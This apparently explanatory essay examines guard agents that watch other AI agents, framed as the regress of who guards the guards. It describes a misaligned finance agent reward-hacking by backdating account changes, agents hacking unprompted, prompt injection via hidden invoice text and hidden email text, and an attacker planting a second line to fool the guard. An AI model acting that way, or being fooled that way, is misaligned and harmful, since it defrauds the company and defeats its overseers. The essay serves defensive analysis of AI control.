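# Using AI agents to protect against malicious AI agents

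## What it means to guard AI agents with other agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a company's accounts. Agents can do harm because somebody directs them to, or because of a fault in what they read or how they were trained. One proposed defence is a guard agent, which watches, restricts or repairs the work of other agents, or defends systems against them. Vendors call this a "guardian agent". In October 2026 Microsoft announced a product of that name, which follows the activity of a company's other agents and narrows their permissions as the risk rises, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026). Academic prototypes have existed since at least 2025.

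### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is a large language model, a program that takes in text and can only produce more text. Ordinary software around the model, called scaffolding, passes it the user's task and reads its output. When the output is a request to use a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next, and the process repeats. The tools might search a mailbox, run a command or send money. Permissions determine which mailbox, folders and bank accounts each tool can access, and how much money it can send.

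*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a new class of security problems to this step from writing to acting. A chatbot's bad paragraph does harm only if somebody reads it and acts on it, whereas an agent's bad output can open files, fetch passwords or move funds before any human reviewer intervenes. But an agent can affect files, networks or money only through tools and other interfaces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, calls the set of these interfaces the action boundary. A guard that checks actions at this boundary can stop a bad one even if nobody understands what happened inside the model.

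### The invoice

Suppose a company uses a finance agent to pay its suppliers. The agent opens emailed invoices, matches each one to a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account in the company's records and prepares the payment. An invoice for $48,000 arrives from a real supplier, for goods the company ordered. But an attacker has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added an instruction to the invoice, in white type on a white page, to replace the bank account on file with a new one before paying. The finance agent makes the change and prepares the payment. Before the money leaves, a guard agent reviews the payment and must approve, hold or refuse it.

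The attack on the finance agent is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads and the agent treats them as orders. It works because a language model receives the owner's task, the company's rules and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text, and nothing in the model's construction firmly separates the text it should obey from the text it should only process. Databases had a comparable weakness, which engineers dealt with by keeping commands and data apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts that developers have tried to mark which text is which for language models as well, but persistent attackers have kept getting past the markings. An agent also cannot ignore every instruction it comes across, because much useful work requires following instructions found during a task.

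At the Black Hat security conference in 2024, Michael Bargury, the technology chief of the security firm Zenity, demonstrated an attack similar to the invoice case. He showed how hidden text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant replace one set of banking details with another. The victim did not have to open the email, because Copilot pulled in mail by default, according to TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections*. Copilot showed the wrong details to a person, who might still have noticed, but a finance agent that pays on its own would send the money without a person reviewing the details.

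A standard precaution is least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its present task needs. The finance agent needs to read invoices and prepare payments but not to edit suppliers' bank details, and without that right it could not carry out the planted instruction. Express Computer's *Tenable research finds no-code agentic AI can be used for financial fraud* describes a travel-booking agent that Tenable, a security company, built and gave broad editing rights so that it could change travel dates. Those rights also covered the price field, and Tenable's researchers got the agent to set the price of a trip to $0.

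Unneeded access rights tend to build up by accident. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes a common case in which a team gives an agent read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader rights than the fixes require. Rights that look harmless individually can also be risky together, because an agent with access to mail, files and a code repository can connect information across all of them. Microsoft advises companies to give each agent its own identity and a named human owner, to keep reading and writing in separate roles, and to grant higher privileges only for as long as a job needs them.

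Limiting a program to the rights it needs is harder with agents than with ordinary software. The maker of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions once. An agent gets a new task with every request, in everyday language, and a person or another program has to turn each request into a list of rights. Even a perfect list wouldn't stop every attack. A finance agent must be able to pay invoices, so a planted instruction to pay the same invoice twice might require no extra rights. To catch that, a guard has to check the particular payment.

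### Where ill intent comes from

An agent's harmful goal can come from its operator, from an outsider who has redirected it, or from its training. A guard has to look for evidence in a different place in each case.

A malicious operator is a person who directs an agent to do harm. Suppose a clerk in the accounts department tells the finance agent to pay a shell company that he owns. Nobody has tampered with anything, and the agent does what its user asks. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* describes similar runs, in which an agent moved data off a corporate machine under an employee's credentials and every signal looked normal. A guard that compares the agent's actions with its orders will find that they match. It needs a standard that the operator can't override, such as a company rule that whoever adds a supplier may not approve the first payment.

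A hijacked agent has a legitimate task, but an outsider has diverted it, as in the invoice case. The agent's orders are good evidence of the diversion, because the company asked it to pay an invoice and nobody there asked for a new bank account. The source of the change is in the document, but the guard must also read the document to find it.

A misaligned agent pursues aims that its developer and operator did not intend. For example, if training rewarded the finance agent for clearing invoices quickly, it might backdate account changes to avoid the company's two-day hold on payments to changed accounts. Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, is quoted in Business Today's *'AI models cannot be trusted'* attributing such conduct to the way developers train models to attain results, which often leads to reward hacking, where a model satisfies the measure of success but misses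 its purpose. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* reports experiments in a simulated corporate network where agents doing routine jobs, such as backup maintenance, began offensive hacking without being told to. In such cases there is no planted text or guilty user to find, so the guard has little evidence except the agent's conduct. The agent may also attack the guard, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a potential attacker of the machinery that restrains it.

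Real cases can mix these sources. In SecurityInfoWatch's account, the employee only wanted files moved, but the agent fetched an unvetted compression program from a public repository. In another run, the agent found a second upload route when the first failed.

For some defences, the source of an agent's bad behaviour hardly matters. If a bank's software refuses every transfer above a set sum, it refuses a large one whether the agent was directed by a dishonest clerk, followed an instruction planted by an attacker, or acted on a quirk of its training. A guard that has to judge whether a payment is proper must consider the source, because a payment to the clerk's shell company and one to the attacker's account look wrong for different reasons.

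### In what sense an agent has intent

Ill intent here means behavior directed at a harmful goal, whether the goal comes from the agent's operator, an attacker or the agent's training. The term implies nothing about inner experience. One can test for ill intent by blocking one route to the goal and seeing whether the agent tries another. When a finance agent misreads a digit in an account number, correcting the digit fixes the error. But if the bank rejects a transfer to an attacker's account and the agent then splits the sum or tries a different payment system, it makes sense to describe its behavior by its goal. A guard can stop an error by blocking a single action, but an agent with ill intent may look for another way to reach its goal.

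An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that an organisation that gives an AI model tasks, access and discretion has put it in the position of an insider, and that counterintelligence has long dealt with insiders. The essay grants that models do not betray anyone for money or ideology, as spies do. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, similarly wants companies to treat models as insider risks, because any capable actor with access to important systems, malicious or not, can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control.

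### What guard agents do

A guard's best-known job is to review actions before they take effect. It can check what goes into an agent or what comes out. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways to check inputs. A system may accept material only from approved sources, or it may use a model to detect malicious text. The invoice would pass a source check because the supplier is genuine. When checking outputs, the guard examines the proposed action, in this case the payment.

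*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) reports a test of a simple guard placed among a group of agents. The guard intercepted their messages and ended the run as soon as it judged one of them to be acting adversarially. It reduced the number of successful attacks for every model tested, though some still succeeded. The researchers also ran 500 episodes per environment with no attacker and had a language model grade the agents' plans. The plans averaged 3.67 out of 5 with the guard and 3.56 without it, which was not a significant difference. This is encouraging, but the grades don't measure the time and computing that a guard adds.

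Some harm shows only over time. If the finance agent changes the supplier's account on Monday and pays the invoice on Thursday, each step may look routine. Guards therefore also watch records for suspicious patterns. The guardian in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, keeps a log for each agent *i*:

H_i = [(t₁, m₁), (t₂, m₂), …]

where each m is a message and t is the turn in which the agent produced it. When a new message appears, a language model reads the whole log together with the message and returns a suspicion score, which the system compares with a threshold. The message then joins the log whatever the verdict. There is also a case for keeping the watcher separate from the agents at work. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) the argument is that each working agent sees only its own part of a conversation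 and so cannot detect several others acting in concert.

A guard can contain a suspected agent to different degrees. Microsoft's system can block an agent from writing while still letting it read, cut its network connections, shorten its access, ask for a human's approval or stop it altogether. In an example from Help Net Security, an expense-processing agent encounters suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its job. The system then removes its power to approve expenses but lets it keep reviewing them.

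Other guards secure the systems that agents work in. Microsoft's Project Perception, the security system that includes Guardian Agents, has red agents that look for ways an attacker could get in, blue agents that work out which of these matter, and green agents that fix them. Google released a similar set in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. At the company in the example, a red agent might find that anyone with access to the supplier records can change a bank account without a second confirmation, and a green agent might then require one.

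After an incident, guards can help investigate. In the invoice fraud, an investigator would want to trace the new account number back to the hidden line, then find every other payment the agent prepared after reading mail from the same address. Both steps depend on what the company recorded. Microsoft recommends logging which agent acted, in what role, on which resource and on whose behalf, and warns that a log of only the model's replies is useless for forensics.

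### One's own agents and a stranger's

Most of these jobs require the guard to have some knowledge of, and control over, the agent it watches. A company knows what its own agents are for, keeps their logs and can withdraw their permissions. It has neither that knowledge nor that control with an outsider's agents. If the attacker behind the invoice uses an agent to write and send ten thousand more, the company sees only the emails that reach it. Its guards can screen those emails and fix the weaknesses they exploit, but they cannot look up the sending agent's task or switch the agent off.

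Microsoft designed Project Perception, which it presented in July 2026, for threats from outside a company, and in October it extended the project to threats from inside with the Guardian Agents, according to Infobae's *"Lamentablemente, los modelos más avanzados no son confiables", Microsoft reconoce el riesgo* (2026). Agents that employees install without permission fall between the two. They run on the company's machines, but until someone discovers them and gives them an identity, the company has little more control over them than over an outsider's agents. One company's own agents may also be an outside threat to another, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

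### The guard's own model

Gallot said that the most capable models, including those of Microsoft's partners, "cannot be trusted". TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* quotes a post in which her colleague Nadim Abdo concluded that nobody should ask a model to be its own security authority. But a guard agent is also built on a model. When the guard checks the $48,000 payment, it may read the same invoice in the same single stream of text, and an attacker who expects a guard can plant a second line to convince it that the treasurer has already confirmed the new account.

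*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) says that guard models inherit the vulnerabilities of the models they watch. If the finance agent could not tell an order from a line in an invoice, a guard that runs on the same kind of model might not be able to either. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, warns that attackers can use prompt injection against agents that defenders employ to find flaws or examine untrusted material. A guard that is separate from the finance agent can still have faults from its own training. The company could appoint another guard to check the first, but that one would seem to need checking too.

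## Who guards the guards: the regress and its ways out

The worry that every guard agent needs a further guard rests on the following argument:

1. No agent is trustworthy enough to work without a guard.
2. A guard agent is an agent.
3. So no guard agent is trustworthy enough to work without a guard.
4. Only another guard agent can guard a guard agent.
5. So every guard agent needs another guard agent, and the series has no last member.
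6. A series of guards protects nothing unless it ends in something that needs no guard.
7. So guard agents protect nothing.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, line 5 from lines 3 and 4, and the conclusion from lines 5 and 6. Line 2 is true by definition. Anyone who wants to rely on guard agents therefore has to reject line 1, line 4 or line 6.

People often confuse the regress, in which there is no last guard, with the problem of circular evidence. Suppose the company makes its treasurer the last guard, and everybody rightly trusts her. She judges the guard agent by a weekly report that the agent itself writes. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, the report will still describe a quiet week. The regress has ended with the treasurer, but her evidence that the agent is reliable comes from the agent. Additional honest readers of the same report would learn nothing more. She needs evidence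 that the agent can't influence, such as the bank's own record of payments.

### Juvenal and Plato

*Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, "who will guard the guards themselves?", comes from the sixth Satire of the Roman poet Juvenal, though many editors think someone else inserted the lines. Friends advise a husband to lock up his wife and set guards on her, and the speaker replies that a clever wife will begin with the guards. An Oxford undergraduate, E. O. Winstedt, later found thirty-four unknown lines of the poem in a medieval manuscript (Sosin 2000, *Ausonius' Juvenal and the Winstedt Fragment*). Scholars dispute whether Juvenal wrote them. In these lines the guards keep quiet about the woman's affairs in return for her favours.

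The wife who wins over the guards first is like an attacker who plants a second line in the invoice for the guard agent to read. The guards who take payment are colluding with the person they watch. Either way, the husband may be worse off than if he had hired no guards, because he now believes his house is secure.

In Plato's *Republic*, written some five centuries before Juvenal, Socrates says that the guardians of an ideal city must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, took this as the optimistic answer to Juvenal. But Glaucon is talking about drunkenness, and a little later Socrates proposes precautions that he would hardly need if he shared that optimism.

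In Plato's Republic, Socrates wants to watch candidates for guardian from childhood. He would set them tasks in which they are likely to forget their duty or be deceived, then test them with pain, fear and pleasure. He worries that the city's armed helpers could turn on the citizens as hungry or ill-trained sheepdogs turn on the sheep. Glaucon says their education has surely been good, but Socrates won't affirm it, so he adds rules about how they live. They may own only necessities, keep no house or storeroom closed to others, and handle no gold or silver, and their pay must leave no surplus at the end of the year.

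These rules reduce what a guardian could gain from betraying the city and make betrayal easier to spot. But somebody still has to run the tests and judge the results. In the dialogue, the city's founders do this, and nobody tests them. They also plan to persuade the guardians of a useful falsehood about their origins.

### The true game

Hurwicz gave his lecture on receiving a share of the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for mechanism design, the study of how to devise rules that lead people with their own interests to a desired outcome. He described the rules of a game as the strategies open to each player and the outcome that each combination of strategies produces. A game consists of these rules and how much each player values each outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

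Some economists held that such an equilibrium enforces itself, since nobody has a reason to depart from it. Hurwicz disagreed. Their reasoning compares only the strategies that the rules allow, and a player may also cheat. He called the permitted strategies legal and the others illegal. The true game includes both, so that player *i* chooses from

S_i = L_i ∪ I_i, where L_i ∩ I_i = ∅

with L_i the legal strategies and I_i the illegal ones. In a strong sense, enforcement succeeds if every illegal strategy is worse for the player than some legal one, whatever the others do. In symbols, for each *s* in I_i there is an *l* in L_i such that

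u_i(l, s₋ᵢ) > u_i(s, s₋ᵢ) for every s₋ᵢ

where u_i is the value of the outcome to player *i* and s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else. Hurwicz thought this too much to ask. If everybody else is cheating, even a normally law-abiding player may lose by staying honest, so he preferred a somewhat weaker standard.

The distinction between the legal game and the true game helps in designing a system of guards. In the company's legal game, the finance agent prepares a payment and the guard approves, holds or refuses it according to the rules. In the true game, the finance agent can also edit the supplier's record, and the guard can approve a payment because the invoice contains an instruction to do so. A design that looks safe when only legal moves are considered may fail when illegal ones are included. The analysis should cover the guard's own illegal moves, which a designer will miss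 by thinking of the guard as part of the rules rather than as a player.

### Ways out of the regress

In Hurwicz's version of Juvenal's problem, first-level guards need second-level guards, who need guards of their own, and so on, but nobody has infinitely many guards. If each guard watched several others, a finite number might be enough, but the guards could run out of capacity. Yet Hurwicz noted, from casual observation, that societies enforce many rules fairly well, and he offered several explanations.

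Some rules need no human guard because a physical device enforces them. Hurwicz's examples were a car park device that slashes the tyres of anyone leaving by an unauthorised exit, and a tribe's punishment of leaving the culprit without a boat on an island too far from shore to swim. This works only if someone can build the rule into the device and cheats can't disable or bypass it. The car park device detects only that a car is at the wrong exit, so it would slash an ambulance's tyres too. Hurwicz thought physical devices were perhaps the least important of his answers. This kind of enforcement may matter more with AI agents, since ordinary software can impose a fixed limit, such as a ceiling on transfers, on everything an agent does through it.

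Hurwicz gave more weight to people he called intervenors, who want the rules kept, would not break them personally, and have enough power, money or standing to discourage corruption among lower guards. Well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from such people. On Hurwicz's reading, Glaucon assumed that all guardians are intervenors, but Hurwicz claimed only that intervenors exist and may be rare. This solution also depends on finding them and putting them in the right posts. A guard agent would be an intervenor if training had given its model the aim of keeping the rules, but a company would have to distinguish that model from one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

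If there are no intervenors, voters can take their place. Suppose the first-level guards and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Voters who suffer from the corruption can vote the supervisors out, which gives the supervisors a reason to keep the lower guards honest. Their successors, having seen what happened, have the same reason. Hurwicz assumed free elections, but voters also have to find out about the corruption. If the corrupt guards control the news, voters are as badly placed as the treasurer with her weekly report.

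Self-interest can have a similar effect without elections. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting and had the culprits arrested, which advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame. This works only if exposing the corruption benefits someone with the power to expose it, and if the culprits care about the penalty. Hurwicz didn't claim these conditions always hold, and cited Prohibition as a law that nobody ever enforced effectively.

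Incentives that rely on self-interest are hard to apply to agents. A hijacked agent follows the attacker's instruction whether or not it gains anything, and it has no career to lose. Developers reward and penalise models during training, but a badly chosen reward led the misaligned finance agent to backdate account changes. Penalties remain useful against the people involved, such as a clerk who directs the finance agent to pay his own shell company.

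Hurwicz's last arrangement is a circle of three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so a finite number of guards leaves nobody unwatched. Hurwicz says the circle works if "watching" means succeeding in making the watched guard truthful. The arrangement depends almost entirely on that condition, because a guard might watch attentively but lack the power to correct what it sees, or might see everything and take a share of the stolen treasure.

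A weaker assumption is that an honest guard always keeps the guard it watches honest, and a dishonest guard does nothing. If guard 2 is honest, it keeps guard 1 honest, guard 1 keeps guard 3 honest, and guard 3 keeps guard 2 honest, so one honest guard is enough to secure the whole circle. But all three guards could also be dishonest and split the treasure, and the arrangement itself doesn't determine which case occurs. At least one guard has to be honest for some other reason, and Hurwicz noted that any guard in the circle could also be an intervenor.

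### When the checking tool is corrupt

Hurwicz's guards can take bribes, but he did not consider a case in which the inspection tool is itself corrupt. Ken Thompson had described one in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into executable code that a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version translates the next.

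Thompson began with the puzzle of writing a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs exist, and they can contain any amount of extra material, which they also copy.

He then showed that a compiler can retain information that its source code no longer contains. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. The old compiler doesn't recognise the symbol, so the programmer first writes the number 11 into the source and compiles it. The resulting compiler recognises the symbol, so the programmer can now replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. Every later compiler inherits the number from the executable before it, even though the number is no longer in the source.

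The same method can hide an attack. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a second password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed it, and removed both alterations from the source. After that, the installed compiler still produced a corrupt compiler from the clean source.

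An honest, diligent inspector with the true source code can read every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Recompiling from the clean source doesn't help, because the corrupt compiler does the recompiling. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't totally create yourself, and that no amount of checking source code will change this. He added that an attacker could use an assembler, a loader or the hardware's microcode instead, and that the lower the level, the harder the alteration would be to detect.

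### Checking one tool with another

Following Thompson's advice literally would require everyone to build a computer from scratch. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) offers a less demanding answer, which is to use a second compiler to check the first. Wheeler developed it from an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

Let A be the executable of the suspect compiler, *s* the source code that supposedly produced it, and T a different compiler that can translate *s*. Write c(s, X) for the executable that results from compiling *s* with compiler X. In the simplest case, where A's makers say that they compiled *s* with an earlier build of the same source, the inspector computes

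B = c(s, T)
C = c(s, B)

and checks whether C is identical to A, bit for bit.

B will differ from A because T generates different machine code. But if T translated faithfully, B behaves as the source specifies, and so does A if nobody has tampered with it. Two programs that behave alike should produce the same output from the same input, so C should match A exactly. If A contains something that is not in the source, C will lack it and the two will not match. The inspector never runs A while producing B and C, so A cannot interfere.

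Wheeler advises compiling *s* with A first, to see whether A reproduces itself. This step is a control that checks whether the inspector has all the right settings. It doesn't detect corruption, because a corrupt compiler can also pass. He demonstrated the full method on four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one, which the method exposed. He also proved formally that, under stated assumptions, a match means that the source and the executable correspond.

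The most important assumption is that T doesn't tamper with this compilation in the same way as A. This is weaker than assuming that T is free of malicious code, which the inspector doesn't have to show. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) explains that T may even be malicious, as long as it meets this condition. To escape detection, an attacker must corrupt both compilers so that their effects agree, and usually doesn't know which second compiler the inspector will choose. The inspector can also repeat the test with several second compilers, or write one and keep it secret.

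A match shows only that the source describes the executable. If the source contains malicious code, a faithful compiler will reproduce it in the executable, so somebody still has to read the source. The inspector also relies on the program that compares the files, the machines that run the test, and having obtained the right files.

An older objection to relying on differences between programs rests on work from the 1980s by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replied that his method looks for deliberate sabotage, which two compilers are very unlikely to share by accident, and that it needs the compilers to agree on only one input.

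Neither reply helps much with guard agents. A guard has to judge whatever arrives, and an attacker can keep changing the invoice until one version gets through. Two guards that are working properly may also disagree about an odd payment, whereas Wheeler's comparison has a single right answer. And two guards might both accept the same hidden line even though nobody has tampered with either. Testing is needed to find out whether different models make the same mistakes.

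### Where the trust goes

Each of these answers rejects a particular line of the argument, and each leaves something that people have to trust.

| Way out | What it rejects | What people must now trust |
|---|---|---|
| Physical device | Line 4: something other than an agent can guard an agent | The device and the people who design and maintain it |
| Intervenors | Line 1: some agents need no guard | Whoever selects the intervenors |
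| Voters | Line 4: people can guard the guards | The election and the voters' sources of information |
| Self-interest | Line 1: an agent is trustworthy while honesty pays | Whoever controls the rewards and penalties |
| Circle of guards | Line 6: the series needs no end | At least one guard, honest for some other reason |
| Wheeler's method | Line 6: neither compiler has to be trustworthy alone | The differences between the compilers, and the comparison |

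In computer security, a system's trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. A part outside the base cannot break the system's security, however faulty or malicious it is. A part is "trusted" in this sense if the system depends on it, whether or not it deserves that trust. Wheeler, for example, writes about a supplier who is trusted but not trustworthy.

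If the company relies on a guard agent to stop bad payments, its trusted base includes the guard's model, the software that feeds it documents, and the supplier records it consults. If the bank also refuses all transfers to accounts less than two days old, the trusted base for those transfers shrinks to the bank's software, its record of when each account was opened, and the staff who can change the rule. The bank would block those transfers even if the guard approved every one. *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (Coffee, 2004) draws a similar lesson from Thompson's lecture, that important systems need independent technical and procedural limits on what they can do.

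A smaller base is generally easier to examine, but shrinking it doesn't by itself make it safe. In Wheeler's method, the trusted compiler T is a separate check, so an attacker has to corrupt T as well as A. Wheeler also considers using T to build every new version of A and skipping the comparison, but that would only move Thompson's attack, because everything would then depend on protecting T perfectly.

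### From the same kind to the same risk

Intervenors and self-interest both cast doubt on line 1, the claim that no agent is trustworthy enough to work without a guard. The evidence for that claim comes from cases like Copilot's altered banking details and the travel agent that set a price of $0, where the systems read material from strangers or held broad rights. These failures are good evidence against leaving such agents unguarded, but line 1 covers every agent, whatever its job. People trust a night porter with the key to the front door even if they would not give him the combination to the safe. Similarly, an agent built on the same kind of model as the finance agent may be more trustworthy if its job gives it narrower rights and doesn't require it to read material from strangers.

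A guard can have a narrower task than the agent it checks. Wheeler points out that a simple compiler with few functions is much easier to verify than a general-purpose one, and could make an ideal checker even if nobody would want it for daily work. Likewise, a guard that only decides whether a payment matches its purchase order has fewer ways to go wrong than an agent that runs the accounts department, and the company can test it more thoroughly. But the benefit is limited when the guard has to read text the attacker wrote, as it does when judging an invoice.

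A company can also limit its guard's access. Suppose the guard can hold or refuse payments but can't create them or edit a supplier's record. An attacker who hijacks it can make it approve everything, which leaves the company about as exposed as it would be without a guard, provided that nobody dropped other checks because of the guard. The attacker could also make it refuse everything, which would be costly but quickly noticed. Neither attack lets the guard send money by itself, so the company doesn't need a second guard to stop the first from stealing.

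Plato's rules about property suggest that a guard may also differ in having less to gain. A model earns no salary and can't be bribed with money, so the gain that matters when a guard is hijacked is the attacker's. That gain depends on what the guard can authorise. Capturing a guard that screens one department's payments brings a modest gain. If every agent in the company needs the guard's approval, capturing it is worth far more than capturing any one of them, so an attacker would do well to start with the guard, as the wife does in Juvenal's poem.

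Line 6 also treats protection as all or nothing. Suppose the finance agent prepares 100 fraudulent payments in a year and the guard catches 90 of them. The guard is unreliable and nobody guards it, yet the company loses a tenth of what it would have lost without it. If a second guard caught 90 percent of the remaining ten, only one would get through. This arithmetic fits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker who finds text that gets past the first guard can put it in every invoice. If the second guard accepts the same text, all 100 payments go out.

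## The case that only agents can guard against agents

Supporters of guard agents argue that people are too slow and too few to review what agents do, and that fixed rules are too crude to tell a proper action from a harmful one. They therefore oppose relying only on Hurwicz's physical devices and honest officials, though a company might prefer these because they end the regress without adding another agent. In November 2025, Vasu Jakkal, Microsoft's vice-president of security, told Computer Weekly that "to defend against AI-powered attacks, you need AI-powered defence" (*Microsoft unveils AI agents to automate security operations*).

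### Speed, scale and context

Chris Hughes of Zenity, the firm whose technology chief demonstrated the Copilot attack, argues in SC Media's *How humans will help manage the emergence of Guardian Agents* that attackers already work at machine speed and defenders must match them. If an attack takes seconds, an analyst who opens the alert an hour later can only clean up the damage.

Speed favours any automatic defence, not only agents. A bank's software can refuse an oversized transfer faster than a model can read the invoice. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, writes in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) that malicious activity often finishes before a monitor detects it. He therefore also wants delays or compulsory confirmation for critical actions, and sandboxes, which confine a program to chosen files and connections. A delay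 would work well for the invoice, because the company decides when the money leaves, but it would do little against an intruder who is already copying files.

Hughes argues that companies will soon have far more agents than employees, and that people can't approve every action. Suppose the finance agent prepares 4,000 payments a day and a clerk needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 200 hours a day, or 25 full-time clerks. The shortage of security staff makes this worse. Microsoft's *Ambient and autonomous security for the agentic era* (2025) cites more than four million open cybersecurity jobs and concludes that "human-scale defense alone cannot secure our digital future".

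People also check badly when they have to check constantly. Anthropic, an AI company, tested this with Claude Code, its programming agent, which can either ask the user to approve its actions or run in "auto mode", where a separate model reviews them. The company hired 1,053 testers and swapped one routine request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands, and auto mode would have blocked 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Tiredness explains only part of this, since testers missed about five in six even early in a session. The gap between the testers and auto mode is very large, though Anthropic sells the product, and programmers keen to finish a job may be worse reviewers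 than clerks whose job is to inspect payments.

One argument is that the same action can be harmless or harmful depending on its context. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces some of Claude Code's default rules, which are written in ordinary English for a model to apply. The agent may install software packages that the project already lists, unless it has changed the list during the session. It may make requests that only read data, unless the record clearly shows that it is scouting for a forbidden action. Ordinary software could check whether the list had changed, but deciding what counts as scouting takes judgement.

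Checking the invoice also takes judgement. A rule that accepted every new account would pay the attacker, but refusing them all would block honest payments, because suppliers do change banks. A fixed rule can require a phone call to the number on file, but a person has to make the call and judge the answer.

The case for using agents as guards is strongest where actions are too numerous for people to check and too varied for fixed rules. If only one of these is true, ordinary software or a person is enough. The number of actions that need this kind of checking depends partly on the company. If its software automatically passes payments that match a purchase order and go to a long-established account, perhaps 40 of the 4,000 payments remain, and one clerk can check those in two hours. The work of an agent that writes software has fewer regularities that such rules could use.

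### The cost of holding back

Supporters add that attackers will use agents whatever defenders do, so a company that refuses to use them weakens only itself. Buterin (2025) argues more generally in *d/acc* that holding back technology is unstable outside a totalitarian world, because whoever cheats most will get ahead. He allows exceptions, including the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which has succeeded so far.

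A defence doesn't have to be of the same kind as the attack. Phoning the supplier can expose a fraudulent invoice equally well whether a person or an agent wrote it. Giving up a tool hurts defenders most when it is useful for both attack and defence, as with a program that finds flaws in code. If only attackers have such a program, they will find many flaws to exploit. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) expects that developers who have it too will eventually find the flaws before they release the code.

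### Jakkal, LeCun and Buterin

Jakkal, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Buterin all want AI used for defence, but they have different defenders in mind. Jakkal's agents work for a security department, where a human analyst stays involved and can trace and audit everything the agents do. Microsoft says that analysts who used its agent for sorting suspicious emails detected malicious ones 6.5 times faster, though it is reporting on its own product. Jakkal also warned that AI could become a "double agent", working for an attacker while it helps the company using it.

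In early 2024, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the bolder claim that smarter, good AIs would take down bad ones, as police and armies do. The journalist Billy Perrigo had asked him what would happen if somebody who wanted to dominate others built that goal into an AI. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," LeCun replied (Perrigo, 2024, *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*). Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that nobody would have one if anyone could download capable models for free. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force.

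That answer doesn't explain why the good AIs would be smarter. LeCun wants capable AI to be widely available because he sees the concentration of power in a few companies' proprietary systems as the greater danger, as he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*, 2024). But if everybody has the same models, the attacker has them too, and the defender's advantage must come from something else, such as more computing power or better knowledge of its own records.

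LeCun's good AI may also be a different kind of machine from today's guard agents. In TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), he called large language models an "off-ramp" on the way to real intelligence. He proposed systems with hard-wired objectives, built so that they could not produce an output that broke their guardrails. Such a guard would escape the regress because it would need no guard of its own, but someone would have to build it first. As a more modest example of AI that already worked, he credited it with raising Facebook's automatic detection of hate speech from about 25 percent to 95 percent in roughly four years. That is impressive, but the harm from hate speech depends on how much gets through, whereas a thief succeeds if even one payment does.

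Buterin does not want to rely on a police force at all. His programme, "d/acc" (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), would speed up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority or assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Much of the programme, such as better indoor air and vaccines that many laboratories can make, has nothing to do with agents. He prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central system of defence and use it to attack.

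The AI in Buterin's scheme runs on a person's own device and is loyal to that person. It doesn't have to be as capable as the attacker's AI. Against a superhuman persuader, for example, Buterin wants each person to have an analyser that is only slightly less capable. He concedes that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and he still favours slowing the development of superintelligent AI. In *d/acc* he also recommends building AI as tools, for now, rather than as highly autonomous agents. So he supports using AI for defence but doesn't claim that only agents can provide it.

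### Why a guard might do better than the agent it watches

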